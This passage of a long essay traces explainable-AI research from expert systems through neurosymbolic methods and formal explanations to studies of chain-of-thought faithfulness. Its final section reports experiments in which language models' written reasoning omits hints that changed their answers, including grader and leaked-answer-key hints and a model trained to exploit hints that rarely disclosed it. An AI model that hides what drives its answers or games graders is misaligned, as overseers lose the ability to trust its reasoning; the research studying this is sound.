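If a third of the field worked in this tradition, rules were hardly forgotten in 2018. But no paper on fuzzy logic appears among Jacovi's ten. Most likely, fuzzy-logic researchers wrote many papers that other computer scientists rarely cited. The one-third share also depends heavily on what counts as XAI. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar work on fuzzy systems, and a search that included their community's terms, such as "interpretable fuzzy systems", would find more of its papers than Jacovi's search did.

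### What the counts leave out

The choice of keywords affects all these studies. None of Jacovi's 20 terms is "expert system", "rule extraction" or "justification". Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called methods that need only a network's inputs and outputs "pedagogical"; most researchers now call them "model-agnostic", so a search for the modern term misses the older papers. Jacovi acknowledges that the vocabulary is much more recent than the research, and that his collection favours influential papers and those that describe themselves as XAI.

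Following citations recovers older papers only if they still have links to newer ones. A paper from 1985, for example, enters Cunningham and Greene's network only if it has links to at least two papers in the core collection. A paper that everyone has forgotten isn't in the data, so the network can't show how much earlier work the field has lost.

Any field that grows quickly will cite mostly recent work, because most of the work it could cite is recent. To show that XAI neglects its past more than other fields do, someone would have to compare it with another field that grew at the same rate. Neither Jacovi nor Cunningham and Greene make that comparison.

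Finally, a citation shows only that a title appears in a list of references. Researchers can cite a paper they have not used, or use an idea they learned from a textbook or a colleague. William Clancey, for example, co-authored both reviews of explanation research that Mueller led for DARPA's programme or following it, so he personally brought his experience of MYCIN to the new field in a way that citation counts don't measure.

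Papers that cite earlier work can also misreport it. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) set out to update a small survey from 2017. They report that none of the 23 papers in that survey had tested anything on people, but the survey's own table lists five as having done so.

### Research on how people explain

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) carried out that survey in *Explainable AI* to support an argument about a different kind of neglect. They argued that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and ignoring what philosophers and psychologists knew about how people explain things to one another.

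Miller and colleagues took their evidence from the reading list on the website of that year's main workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had invited researchers to suggest papers, and by 16 May 2017 the list had 23. Miller and colleagues excluded one, a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged that five more were not about explainable AI. They scored the remaining 17 on two criteria.

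The first point was whether a paper cited research on human explanation. The cited work had to be mainly about how people explain things, test its claims on people, and either come from outside computer science or say something about explanation in general. Five of the 17 papers cited such work, 11 did not, and one was unclear. (The count is four in the text but five in the table of results.) Only one of the five built on the research. The second point was whether a paper evaluated its method with data from human behaviour. Four did, 10 did not, and three had no method to evaluate.

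Miller and colleagues call this a light scan that merely illustrates their point, and it can't support more than that. But the reading list included a 1991 article on the Explainable Expert Systems project and van Lent's 2004 paper on the infantry game, so at least some people in the new field thought the old work was worth reading.

The 1991 article scored zero on both points, so neglect of the social sciences did not begin with deep learning. The scoring was rather strict, since Moore and Paris had drawn on studies of human dialogue in the same project and the same year. It was generous to Van Lent and colleagues, who received credit for testing on people although the Army's evaluation of their game contained nothing specific about the explanations.

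Miller (2017) reviewed the neglected research at much greater length in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, and said that most work in the field relied only on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. The review did reach XAI researchers. By 2022 it was one of the ten papers in Jacovi's table, and XAI papers in computer science were also citing psychologists such as Denis Hilton, whose work Miller recommended. They still cited Hempel and Oppenheim too, even though social scientists had abandoned the pair's model and Miller and colleagues had advised against using it.

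Citing this research did not necessarily lead anyone to test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 XAI papers, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. They read these 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the XAI papers, included some kind of study with people. Only 11 of the 253 cited the 2017 survey, and 6 of those 11 included tests of their methods on people, about the same proportion as among the rest.

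The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search terms were "human" or "user" followed by words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers with user studies, the true figure would be only 7%. The studies they did find also had weaknesses. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants thought an explanation was explainable.

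Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) write in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that developers of new XAI systems often ignore what researchers learned in more than 40 years of work on explaining AI to people, from expert systems to tutoring programs. They say developers typically start from an assertion, such as that explanations should be simple, and end with an algorithm that implements it, without evidence that the assertion is right or that the system helps anyone.

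Clancey and his co-authors add that researchers have "repeatedly discovered" the same desirable features of an explanation system. In their table of concepts, they trace the idea of a user model to a 1988 paper by Robert Kass and Tim Finin, and they credit Wick and Thompson (1992) with the distinction between explaining a whole system and explaining one decision. They did not count how many XAI systems ignored the earlier work, and Clancey and several of the others had a personal interest in its reputation. But they knew both literatures unusually well, and their claim of repeated discovery can be checked against particular ideas.

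### Three ideas that came back

One such idea is that a record of what a program did is not an adequate explanation. Swartout and Moore had called the opposite belief the "recap as explanation" myth. In 2020 Beaudouin and colleagues wrote that making an algorithm's inner workings available doesn't make them comprehensible, and that outside a lawsuit or an accident investigation, publishing the source code may explain very little. They cite Clancey and Swartout in their short history of the subject, but for the point about source code they cite a 2018 law article and a report by an engineering association.

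The two claims are similar, but they also differ too much for the later one to count as a rediscovery. Clancey's students could read the tetracycline rule but didn't know the reason for it. Beaudouin and colleagues have in mind a reader who finds the code itself too hard to follow.

The computer scientist Edward Felten came closer to Clancey's point in 2017. According to the 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues, he observed that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions are consistent with the law or with morality, which is a request for a justification. An applicant can know that a lender's formula subtracts points for her postcode without knowing what justifies this, just as a student can know that children under 8 do not get tetracycline without knowing why. Felten listed this as one of four social problems with algorithms, alongside trade secrecy,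 complexity and unreasonable decisions. His concern was justice, and the review does not connect it with expert systems, so he probably arrived at the idea independently.

The second idea, that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it, has a more complicated history. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adapted its explanations to the user in 1981, and Moore and Paris's system kept a record of what each user knew. Beaudouin and colleagues argue for the same idea using the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. An engineer investigating the failure needs a detailed account of every subsystem, while the driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must brake. They cite none of the earlier research in this passage, and elsewhere they support the general point with a European Commission paper that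 says information should be "tailored to the particular context".

Miller and colleagues also knew of the older research, since their first paragraph cites the 1984 book on MYCIN and a 1993 chapter by Swartout and Moore. Yet they rely on Hilton and the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that speakers should say only what is necessary and relevant, to argue that explanation is a kind of conversation, although Moore and Swartout had already built a system that treated it as one. Later historians passed over that system too. Schwalbe and Finzel mention expert systems in their history of XAI, but credit Miller with an important contribution to putting the user first.

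DARPA's call is the exception, because it asked for a dialogue with users and cited the research on Explainable Expert Systems, so there the idea came from the earlier work. Elsewhere, people mostly reinvented it. They knew of the earlier projects but took their arguments from law, psychology and philosophy. This is not very surprising, since anyone who has taught a class could think of the idea. Even the 1988 paper on user models was not the first to propose it, as Mueller and colleagues trace it to at least 1970.

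But in 2021 Mueller and colleagues found it remarkable that most proposed XAI systems still gave every user the same explanation.

The third idea, fitting a readable model to an opaque one, is the one most clearly inherited from earlier work. TREPAN applied it to whole networks in 1996. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to single predictions with LIME, and they cite TREPAN. The rule-extraction community in Cunningham and Greene's network also shows that Ribeiro and colleagues had a continuous literature to draw on.

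Ribeiro and colleagues' reference to TREPAN shows that the older method had not been forgotten, though it does not prove that they got the idea from it, since researchers often find earlier work only after doing their own. But later researchers who learn the subject from its most cited papers will meet LIME first, and may well assume that surrogate models date from 2016.

### Whether the old work still applied

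Some of the old research may have gone uncited because it was no use. The 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues quotes Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, who wrote in 2017 that work at the time faced "unprecedented difficulties". Models had become more complex, people were using them for more kinds of task, and the models were making more decisions on their own.

This argument is a good one for methods, because a trace needs written rules and a readable extracted tree needs named inputs. If this is why researchers neglected the old methods, they should have neglected them most where the inputs are images and least where the inputs are named measurements. The citation evidence fits this fairly well. Explanation research in computer vision relies on recent work, while research on rule extraction, which works best on tables of named measurements, has continued.

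The argument seems weaker for lessons about people. A user who doesn't understand the first answer will want to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer came from 500 rules or 60 million parameters. But Moore and Swartout's way of handling such questions depended on written knowledge of terms and purposes, which a deep network doesn't have. So a developer in 2016 could accept everything they said about users and still be unable to reuse their program.

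Testing explanations on users requires no such knowledge, so the change of technology can't easily explain why later researchers rarely did it. Forgetting can't easily explain it either, because researchers on expert systems had also rarely run such tests.

That leaves fairly few results that researchers could have used in 2016 without rules or a knowledge base. The best examples are Clancey's account of what students could not learn from a trace, and Ye and Johnson's finding that auditors responded more to reasons than to steps. The designers of saliency maps could have learned from either one that many users would want to know why the highlighted pixels mattered.

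## 2017 to 2026: rules and logic applied to deep networks

Most explanation research focused on scores and highlighted pixels, but some researchers tried to extract rules, trees and logical formulas from deep networks or build them in. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 of these studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, and grouped them by the stage at which symbolic methods were used. In 79 studies, researchers extracted something readable from a trained network. In 71, they used written knowledge to steer the training. The other 123 describe hybrids, neurosymbolic systems that produce each answer partly by using explicit rules or logic.

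### The shift towards hybrids

Stan and colleagues see a marked turn towards hybrids after 2020. Their yearly counts, grouped here into three periods, support a narrower claim.

| Period | Extraction | Knowledge in training | Hybrids | Hybrid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 31% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 37 | 18 | 46 | 46% |
| 2023 to June 2025 | 35 | 42 | 69 | 47% |

The hybrid share jumped in 2020, when the number of hybrid papers rose from 2 to 13, and it has since moved between 42% and 52% without a clear trend. In the last period, the share of studies using knowledge in training rose from 18% to 29%, while the share using extraction fell from 37% to 24%. So researchers in this area did move away from explaining finished networks, as Rudin had urged, but hybrids account for little of the change since 2022.

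The counts also come from a sample. Stan and colleagues began with about 50,000 records and kept only those from leading journals and conferences. A program then grouped 3,749 reports by topic and picked 535 to represent them, using a formula that favoured papers unlike their neighbours. Of these, 262 passed a full reading, and experts suggested another 11 during peer review. This method captures the variety of approaches well but is a poor measure of how common each one is. Still, the review by Ciatto and colleagues, which left out hybrids, found almost the same ratio, with 132 methods for extracting knowledge and 117 for putting it into training.

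Stan and colleagues warn that their search could miss important work that uses different vocabulary, the same problem that affected the citation studies. They also found that researchers evaluate these methods in very different ways and seldom test them on people. They therefore can't say how much any of the three approaches helps users, and they give no overall accuracy figures.

### Distilling a network into a tree

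Distillation means training a simple model to reproduce the output probabilities of a complex one. It extends the approach of TREPAN, which used only the network's final answers.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is high and there is either no past default or a guarantor. A network has learned from the bank's past decisions, and a researcher who doesn't know the rule wants to find out what the network learned. She asks it for the probability of approval for each kind of applicant:

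| | No default, guarantor | No default, no guarantor | Past default, guarantor | Past default, no guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Low income | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A program can then build the tree as follows:

1. Try each feature as the first test. Split the applicants by it, and add up the squared differences between each probability and the average of its branch. The total is 0.56 for income, 1.035 for past default and 1.155 for the guarantor. Income leaves the least variation, so it becomes the first test.
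2. Repeat this within each branch. Among high-income applicants, the total is 0.25 for past default and 0.34 for the guarantor, so past default comes next.
3. Stop when further tests would not change any answers, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

The finished tree refuses anyone with a low income. It approves everyone else who has no past default, and approves those with a past default only if they have a guarantor. This matches the bank's rule. If the program had seen only "approve" or "refuse", past default and the guarantor would have tied in step 2, because each splits the four high-income applicants into a pair who are both approved and a pair with one approval and one refusal. The probabilities break the tie because the network gives more weight to past default.

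According to Stan and colleagues, small trees often achieve high fidelity on tables of named measurements. On images, the tree either grows too large to read or covers only a small part of the network's behaviour. Small changes in the data can also change the tree substantially. Most of these findings would have been familiar to Craven and Shavlik in 1996, and the better training signal has not solved the problem of inputs, such as pixels, that mean nothing on their own.

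### A rule as part of the training loss

Researchers can also write a rule down first and penalise the network for breaking it. Stan and colleagues give the general form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

L(θ) + λ · L_sym(θ; C)

where L is the usual measure of error, θ stands for the network's parameters, C is the set of written rules, L_sym measures how badly the network breaks them, and λ sets how much that matters.

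One of their toy rules says that a pregnant patient with diabetes is at high risk. A common way to turn such a rule into a number is to take the negative logarithm of the probability that it holds:

L_sym = −ln P(the rule holds)

If a patient is known to be pregnant and diabetic, the rule holds only if she is at high risk. A network that estimates the probability of high risk at 0.3 incurs a penalty of −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and raising the estimate to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.11. For a patient who isn't pregnant, the penalty is zero because the rule can't be broken. Suppose the network also has to estimate whether a pregnant patient has diabetes, and puts that probability at 0.8 and the probability of high risk at 0.3. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the rule fails with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The penalty is then −ln 0.44 = 0.82, and training can reduce it by raising the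 estimate of risk or lowering the estimate of diabetes. Calculating the penalty doesn't require the patient's actual risk, so the rule can also be used to train the network on unlabelled cases.

The penalty does not guarantee that the network will obey. Suppose a clerk has wrongly recorded a pregnant, diabetic patient as low risk. The usual error term for that record is −ln(1 − p), where p is the network's estimate of high risk, and the rule adds −λ ln p. The sum is smallest at

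p = λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the network settles on 0.5, and with λ = 4 on 0.8. A large λ protects the network against bad records, but if the rule is wrong, it also pushes the network toward the wrong answer for every patient the rule covers. KBANN also combined rules with examples, but it used the rules to set the starting weights and then adjusted those weights by training on the examples.

Only restricting the network itself can guarantee that a rule holds. For example, a designer could forbid negative weights on every path from income to the loan score. With the usual rectifying units, a higher income could then never lower the score.

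These methods provide rather limited explanations. Stan and colleagues note that satisfying a constraint shows that a network follows a rule, but not what happens inside the network. A doctor learns that the network follows the rule about diabetes and pregnancy, but not what else affected its estimate for her patient.

### An answer that comes with its derivation

In a hybrid, the rules help to produce the answer. Suppose the bank's applicants send in scanned documents. A neural network reads one applicant's file and estimates that the income is high with probability 0.95, that there is no past default with probability 0.9, and that there is a guarantor with probability 0.6. A separate program applies two written rules:

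- If income is high and there is no past default, approve.
- If income is high and there is a guarantor, approve.

If the three estimates are independent, the chance that the applicant has a clean record or a guarantor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, and the probability of approval is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912. The program can print its derivation along with the answer. The first rule applies with probability 0.855 and the second with 0.57, and each depends on facts that the network read from named documents.

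This derivation is very similar to the one MYCIN gave when a doctor typed HOW. MYCIN's chain ended at information the doctor had entered, whereas this one ends at the network's reading of a payslip, which no rule explains. The derivation is faithful for the part of the decision made by the rules, but the network's part is as opaque as before.

Some hybrids can learn from final decisions alone, without anyone labelling each document by hand. In the example, raising the estimate for "no past default" raises the probability of approval at a rate of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the error in a final decision determines which way training adjusts the network's reading of the documents. But the two rules treat a clean record and a guarantor in the same way. A network that had learned to mix them up would still get every decision right, but it would give a clean record as the reason for approving applicants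 who had only a guarantor. Stan and colleagues warn that shortcuts of this sort can mislead people who rely on a system's named concepts. Labelling some documents would prevent the mix-up, but it would bring back work that the method was supposed to save.

Of the 123 hybrids, Stan and colleagues list 18 that are fuzzy rule systems built as neural networks, so fuzzy-logic researchers, who barely appeared in the citation counts, are well represented here. Hybrids often do as well as ordinary networks in artificial tests, such as questions about simple drawn scenes, but some lose a few percentage points of accuracy on real data.

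### Explanations with a guarantee

A decision tree distilled from a network can disagree with it, and LIME's scores only approximate a model's behaviour near one input. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) notes that the most popular methods often lack rigorous guarantees. It traces a gradual move, from MYCIN and REX to the present, away from explanations in which the result follows by logic and towards statistical ones. Abductive explanations reverse this move, since their results again follow by logic.

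An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, state it formally. Let κ be the model and v the input to explain. A set X of features is sufficient if, for every possible input x,

if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

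and X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is.

Take a loan applicant with a high income, no past default and a guarantor, and suppose that the model follows the bank's rule exactly.

| Values held fixed | Is approval guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| High income | No, a past default and no guarantor would mean refusal |
| No default, guarantor | No, a low income would mean refusal |
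| High income, no default | Yes |
| High income, guarantor | Yes |
| All three | Yes, but one of them is unnecessary |

The applicant therefore has two abductive explanations, high income with no default and high income with a guarantor. Each can be written as an if-then rule that, unlike a rule from a surrogate, is true of the model in every case.

A set is "minimal" here if none of its values is superfluous, even if another explanation has fewer values. If the bank also approved anyone with a large deposit, an applicant with one would have a third explanation, the deposit alone, and the two longer ones would still be minimal.

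The same logic gives contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can reverse the decision if their values change. For this applicant, one set is income alone and the other is the default record together with the guarantor. Every abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, because otherwise the features it leaves out could change and reverse the decision it is supposed to guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang trace this relationship to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on using logic to diagnose faults. Researchers began applying abductive explanations to learned models around 2018, so the idea came to deep learning fairly directly from symbolic AI.

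### The logicians' case against Shapley values

For the loan applicant, Shapley values and abductive explanations agree quite well. If every combination of values is equally likely, the bank approves 37.5% of applicants. The Shapley values divide the remaining 62.5 percentage points into 45.8 for income and 8.3 each for the clean record and the guarantor. Income has the largest score and appears in both abductive explanations. The scores don't show that income and either one of the other two would have been enough.

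In other cases, Shapley values conflict with logic-based explanations. Logicians call a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) starts from the premise that if Shapley values measure importance, they should be closely connected with relevance. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that for some classifiers, an irrelevant feature can get a larger score than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can even score zero while an irrelevant one does not. These are exact Shapley values, so a more accurate version of SHAP would not fix the problem.

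Marques-Silva and Huang's example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. An invented grant scheme with the same number of features shows how the conflict arises. A town gives a grant to residents who qualify under exactly one of three headings. One resident qualifies under none and is refused. Because she meets none of the three headings, she would be refused wherever she lived, so her residence is irrelevant. Yet if all combinations of features are equally likely, her residence gets a score of +0.172 and each of the three failures gets −0.120, so residence has the largest score in absolute terms.

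Shapley values average over the orders in which someone could learn the facts. A person who first learns that the applicant is a resident has good reason to think a grant is more likely, and the score includes that change in expectation even though the later facts make it irrelevant.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such conflicts occur among yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, not just small ones. The proof doesn't show how often they occur in the models that banks or hospitals use.

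*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up paper by the critics, addresses the obvious objection that the two methods measure different things and that a difference between them is not an error in either. It answers that the scores would still mislead anyone who relied on them. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero.

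The reply seems right about the mathematics. The theorem guarantees a zero score only for a feature that never changes the output in any combination, and residence does matter to someone who qualifies under one heading. Shapley values therefore satisfy the guarantee. The plus sign also helps the applicant by showing that residence counted in her favour. But the critics have identified a real danger for users. Many charts rank features by the size of their scores, and a refused applicant who saw residence at the top could easily conclude that she should have lived somewhere else.

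Abductive explanations also have weaknesses. They don't rank the features they list, and one decision can have a great many explanations. Each explanation must hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur, such as an eight-bedroom house of 30 square metres, so it may contain values that are only needed to rule out impossible cases.

### How large a network exact methods can handle

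The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with every input fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) checks whether any change to the released inputs could alter the output. If so, the input just released is fixed again.

For the loan applicant, suppose the program releases the default record first. Income and the guarantor still ensure approval, so the record stays free. Releasing either of those two as well would allow a refusal, so both stay fixed, and the explanation is high income with a guarantor. If the program had started by releasing the guarantor, it would have found the other explanation. It can't save time by testing each input separately and releasing all those that pass, because the default record and the guarantor would both pass, but releasing them together would allow a refusal.

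This takes a lot of computing. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that the leading method, VeriX, makes one verification query per input, or 784 for a 28 × 28 pixel image. Each query is itself a hard problem. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, and finding the explanation with the fewest inputs belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still. The paper also finds that the problem is manageable for certain additive models in which features interact only in small groups with limited overlap. A designer who accepts such a model gets guaranteed explanations with much less computing, which further supports Rudin's position.

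For images, researchers also weaken the guarantee by limiting the free pixels to small changes. An explanation then holds only for pictures close to the original.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) say in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that provably minimal explanations are difficult to compute except for small networks with tens of nonlinear units or inputs with few features. Their algorithm is up to 16 times faster on a network with 100 nonlinear units.

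In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) tried to reach larger networks with a faster, approximate verifier. It calculates a conservative limit on how much a group of inputs could change the output together, so it can drop many inputs from the explanation at once. The explanation is still guaranteed to be valid, but it may include unnecessary inputs. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, the exact method VeriX+ took 185 seconds per image and produced explanations with 338 features on average, while FAME took 7 seconds and needed 322. Both methods find minimal or nearly minimal sets, which can differ in size. The paper says that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations, but its own results for a second traffic-sign network show larger ones, with 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+.

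Boumazouza and colleagues then tried a deeper network, with five convolutional layers, on 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The exact method always ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per photograph and released 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while the full procedure is reported to have released only 241. Either way, the explanations were correct but kept more than half of the pixels on average, so they don't tell a person much.

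De Palma and colleagues went further by changing the definition of an explanation. Their method sorts pixels into those the verifier proves harmless, those for which it finds a change that alters the answer, and those for which it runs out of time. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, which had about 230,000 nonlinear units and was trained to resist small changes. Averaged over three images, the older kind of explanation took about four hours per image and contained 452 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier found no answer-changing example for any of them. The new kind took 74 minutes and contained 457 pixels, of which 207 had such an example and 249 were undecided.

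For comparison, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and started the deep learning boom in computer vision has 290,400 units in its first layer alone. Exact methods are practical for very small networks, and weaker guarantees now extend to larger ones that are still smaller than the 2012 network.

### What carried over from expert systems

Researchers still write explanations in the old readable forms of if-then rules, trees and derivations, and still find that this works best when the inputs have names. Two rules that mean the same thing may not be equally easy to follow. An example is "high income, and either no default or a guarantor" and "high income and no default, or high income and a guarantor". Stan and colleagues cite experiments in which a rule's logical form affected how well people understood it, and in which linking a surrogate model's tests to familiar concepts helped.

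The guarantee has also survived, in an altered form. MYCIN's trace was a true record of the rules it had used. An abductive explanation proves that certain inputs are enough to produce the output, which a trace of an opaque network would not show, but it does not describe the process in between. Two networks that always give the same answers therefore have the same abductive explanations, even if they work in completely different ways. By the strict definition, such an explanation has perfect fidelity but is not faithful. Only hybrids preserve the kind of faithfulness MYCIN had, and only for the reasoning their rules carry out.

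The hand-written knowledge base has survived only in part. People still write the constraints used in training and many of the rules in hybrid systems, but mostly to supplement what a network learns from examples. They usually leave out the justifications, as in MYCIN. For example, the loss includes a penalty for breaking the rule about pregnancy and diabetes but omits the medical reason for the rule, which the penalty doesn't need to work.

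Knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts about named things and how they are related, come closest to the support that Clancey wanted. Some systems use them to explain an output. In a toy example by Stan and colleagues, a patient has diabetes, and diabetes increases the risk of a complication. This gives the doctor a general fact behind the prediction, provided that someone has entered it in the graph. An abductive explanation gives the loan applicant no such fact. It can prove that a high income and a clean record were enough for the bank's decision, but it can't explain why the bank thinks an old default should count against anyone.

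## 2022 to 2026: language models that explain themselves in words

A chatbot will readily give a reason why a bank might hold an old default against a borrower, which an abductive explanation does not do. The language model behind the chatbot is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word, from training text that includes plenty of writing about credit risk. Users can also type "why?" to ask how the model reached its own answer and get a reply in English, as MYCIN's users could.

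Language models can also write out the steps that lead to an answer, called a chain of thought. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that models solved more mathematics and logic problems when the prompt led them to write these steps first (Mehta, 2026, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*). Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought by rewarding those that end in a correct answer. Because the reward depends on the answer, this training doesn't require the steps to show accurately how the model reached it.

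### A chain of thought beside a rule trace

MYCIN's rule trace was a record of the rules it had applied. A chain of thought looks similar because it also lists steps that lead from the evidence to a conclusion, but those steps are more output from the same network that produces the answer.

The chain of thought can still affect the answer, because a language model calculates each new token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. But that text also includes the original question, so the model can also reach the answer without using the steps in between. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as influence running from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also influence the answer directly (P → A).

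Suppose a chemistry question comes with a remark that a professor favours answer B. The model may choose B because of the remark but justify it with chemistry in its chain of thought. Even if every step were true, a reader couldn't tell that the remark had determined the answer. MYCIN's trace had gaps too, but the program had used every rule it listed. A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to show the reasoning the model used, as *Position* (2026) points out.

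### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test a chain of thought by adding a cue to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then checking whether the chain mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with a set of hard reasoning tasks. For example, they arranged the answers to sample questions in a pattern of positions, or attributed an answer to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

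In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, but the model disclosed this in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

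Young repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the chain of thought had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a very poor guide to its score. The type of hint mattered more:

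| What the hint claimed | Share of chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be included. The chains of thought most often left out hints that pressured the model to agree with someone or with itself. A doctor who mentions her own suspicion when asking for a diagnosis gives the model this kind of hint.

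The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. When Young scored the same chains a second way, by searching for keywords and sending unclear cases to three other language models, the overall rate rose to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. The tests are good evidence that chains of thought often leave out a decisive influence, but they don't reliably show which model does so least.

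Mehta found a lower reporting rate, 20.7%, for 11 models in December 2025, but this counts every question with a hint, including those where the hint had no effect. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models noticed the hints and chose not to report them. The follow-up question can't establish that, because the original question was still in the conversation and a model could have found the hint only after being asked. Telling the models to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The 68.2% figure is doubtful because the program that counted reports searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it might have counted replies that correctly said there were no hints.

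Many products separate the model's "thinking" text from its final answer, and the answer users see may be less complete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed a model. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. It appeared in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. A developer who reads the thinking text may therefore find an influence that the user never sees.

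Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is not a reliable way to learn what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted sentences into models' thinking text, such as one that gave a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models rarely disclosed this in their later explanations.

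### What a missing hint proves

The best objection to the hint tests is that an incomplete explanation may still be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a network's computation is spread over so many units that a few sentences must leave most of it out. They ran hint tests on three fairly small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the failed chains.

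In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have affected it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains in many settings and for 60% in one. In the other, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one step at a time. For one of the models, unlearning a step changed the answer for at least half of the chains they could test. They also found that a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write arguments for B, which then make B more likely.

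These results show that the chains affected the answers, but a chain can affect an answer without correctly describing what caused it. For example, if the model argued for B only because of the professor, its arguments would still pass the three-dots test as long as its answer depended on them.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. If c of n chains mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is

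1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With 16 attempts, one model came close to 90% for the professor's hint, which they take as a sign that its single chains were incomplete and not unfaithful. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its chains will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

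Wallis and Shortliffe had said that MYCIN's explanations accurately described part of its reasoning, and Zaman and Srivastava make a similar case for chains of thought. MYCIN's developers knew which part the explanations left out because they had written the program, but nobody has a list of what a chain of thought leaves out.

### Steps that look alike

Even when the steps are on the page, readers can't easily tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by stopping a model just before it and just after it, and letting the model finish the problem 50 times from each point. The step's importance, or advantage, is

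A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the share of completions that reach the model's original answer from the text s, and Q is the share that do so once step a has been added.

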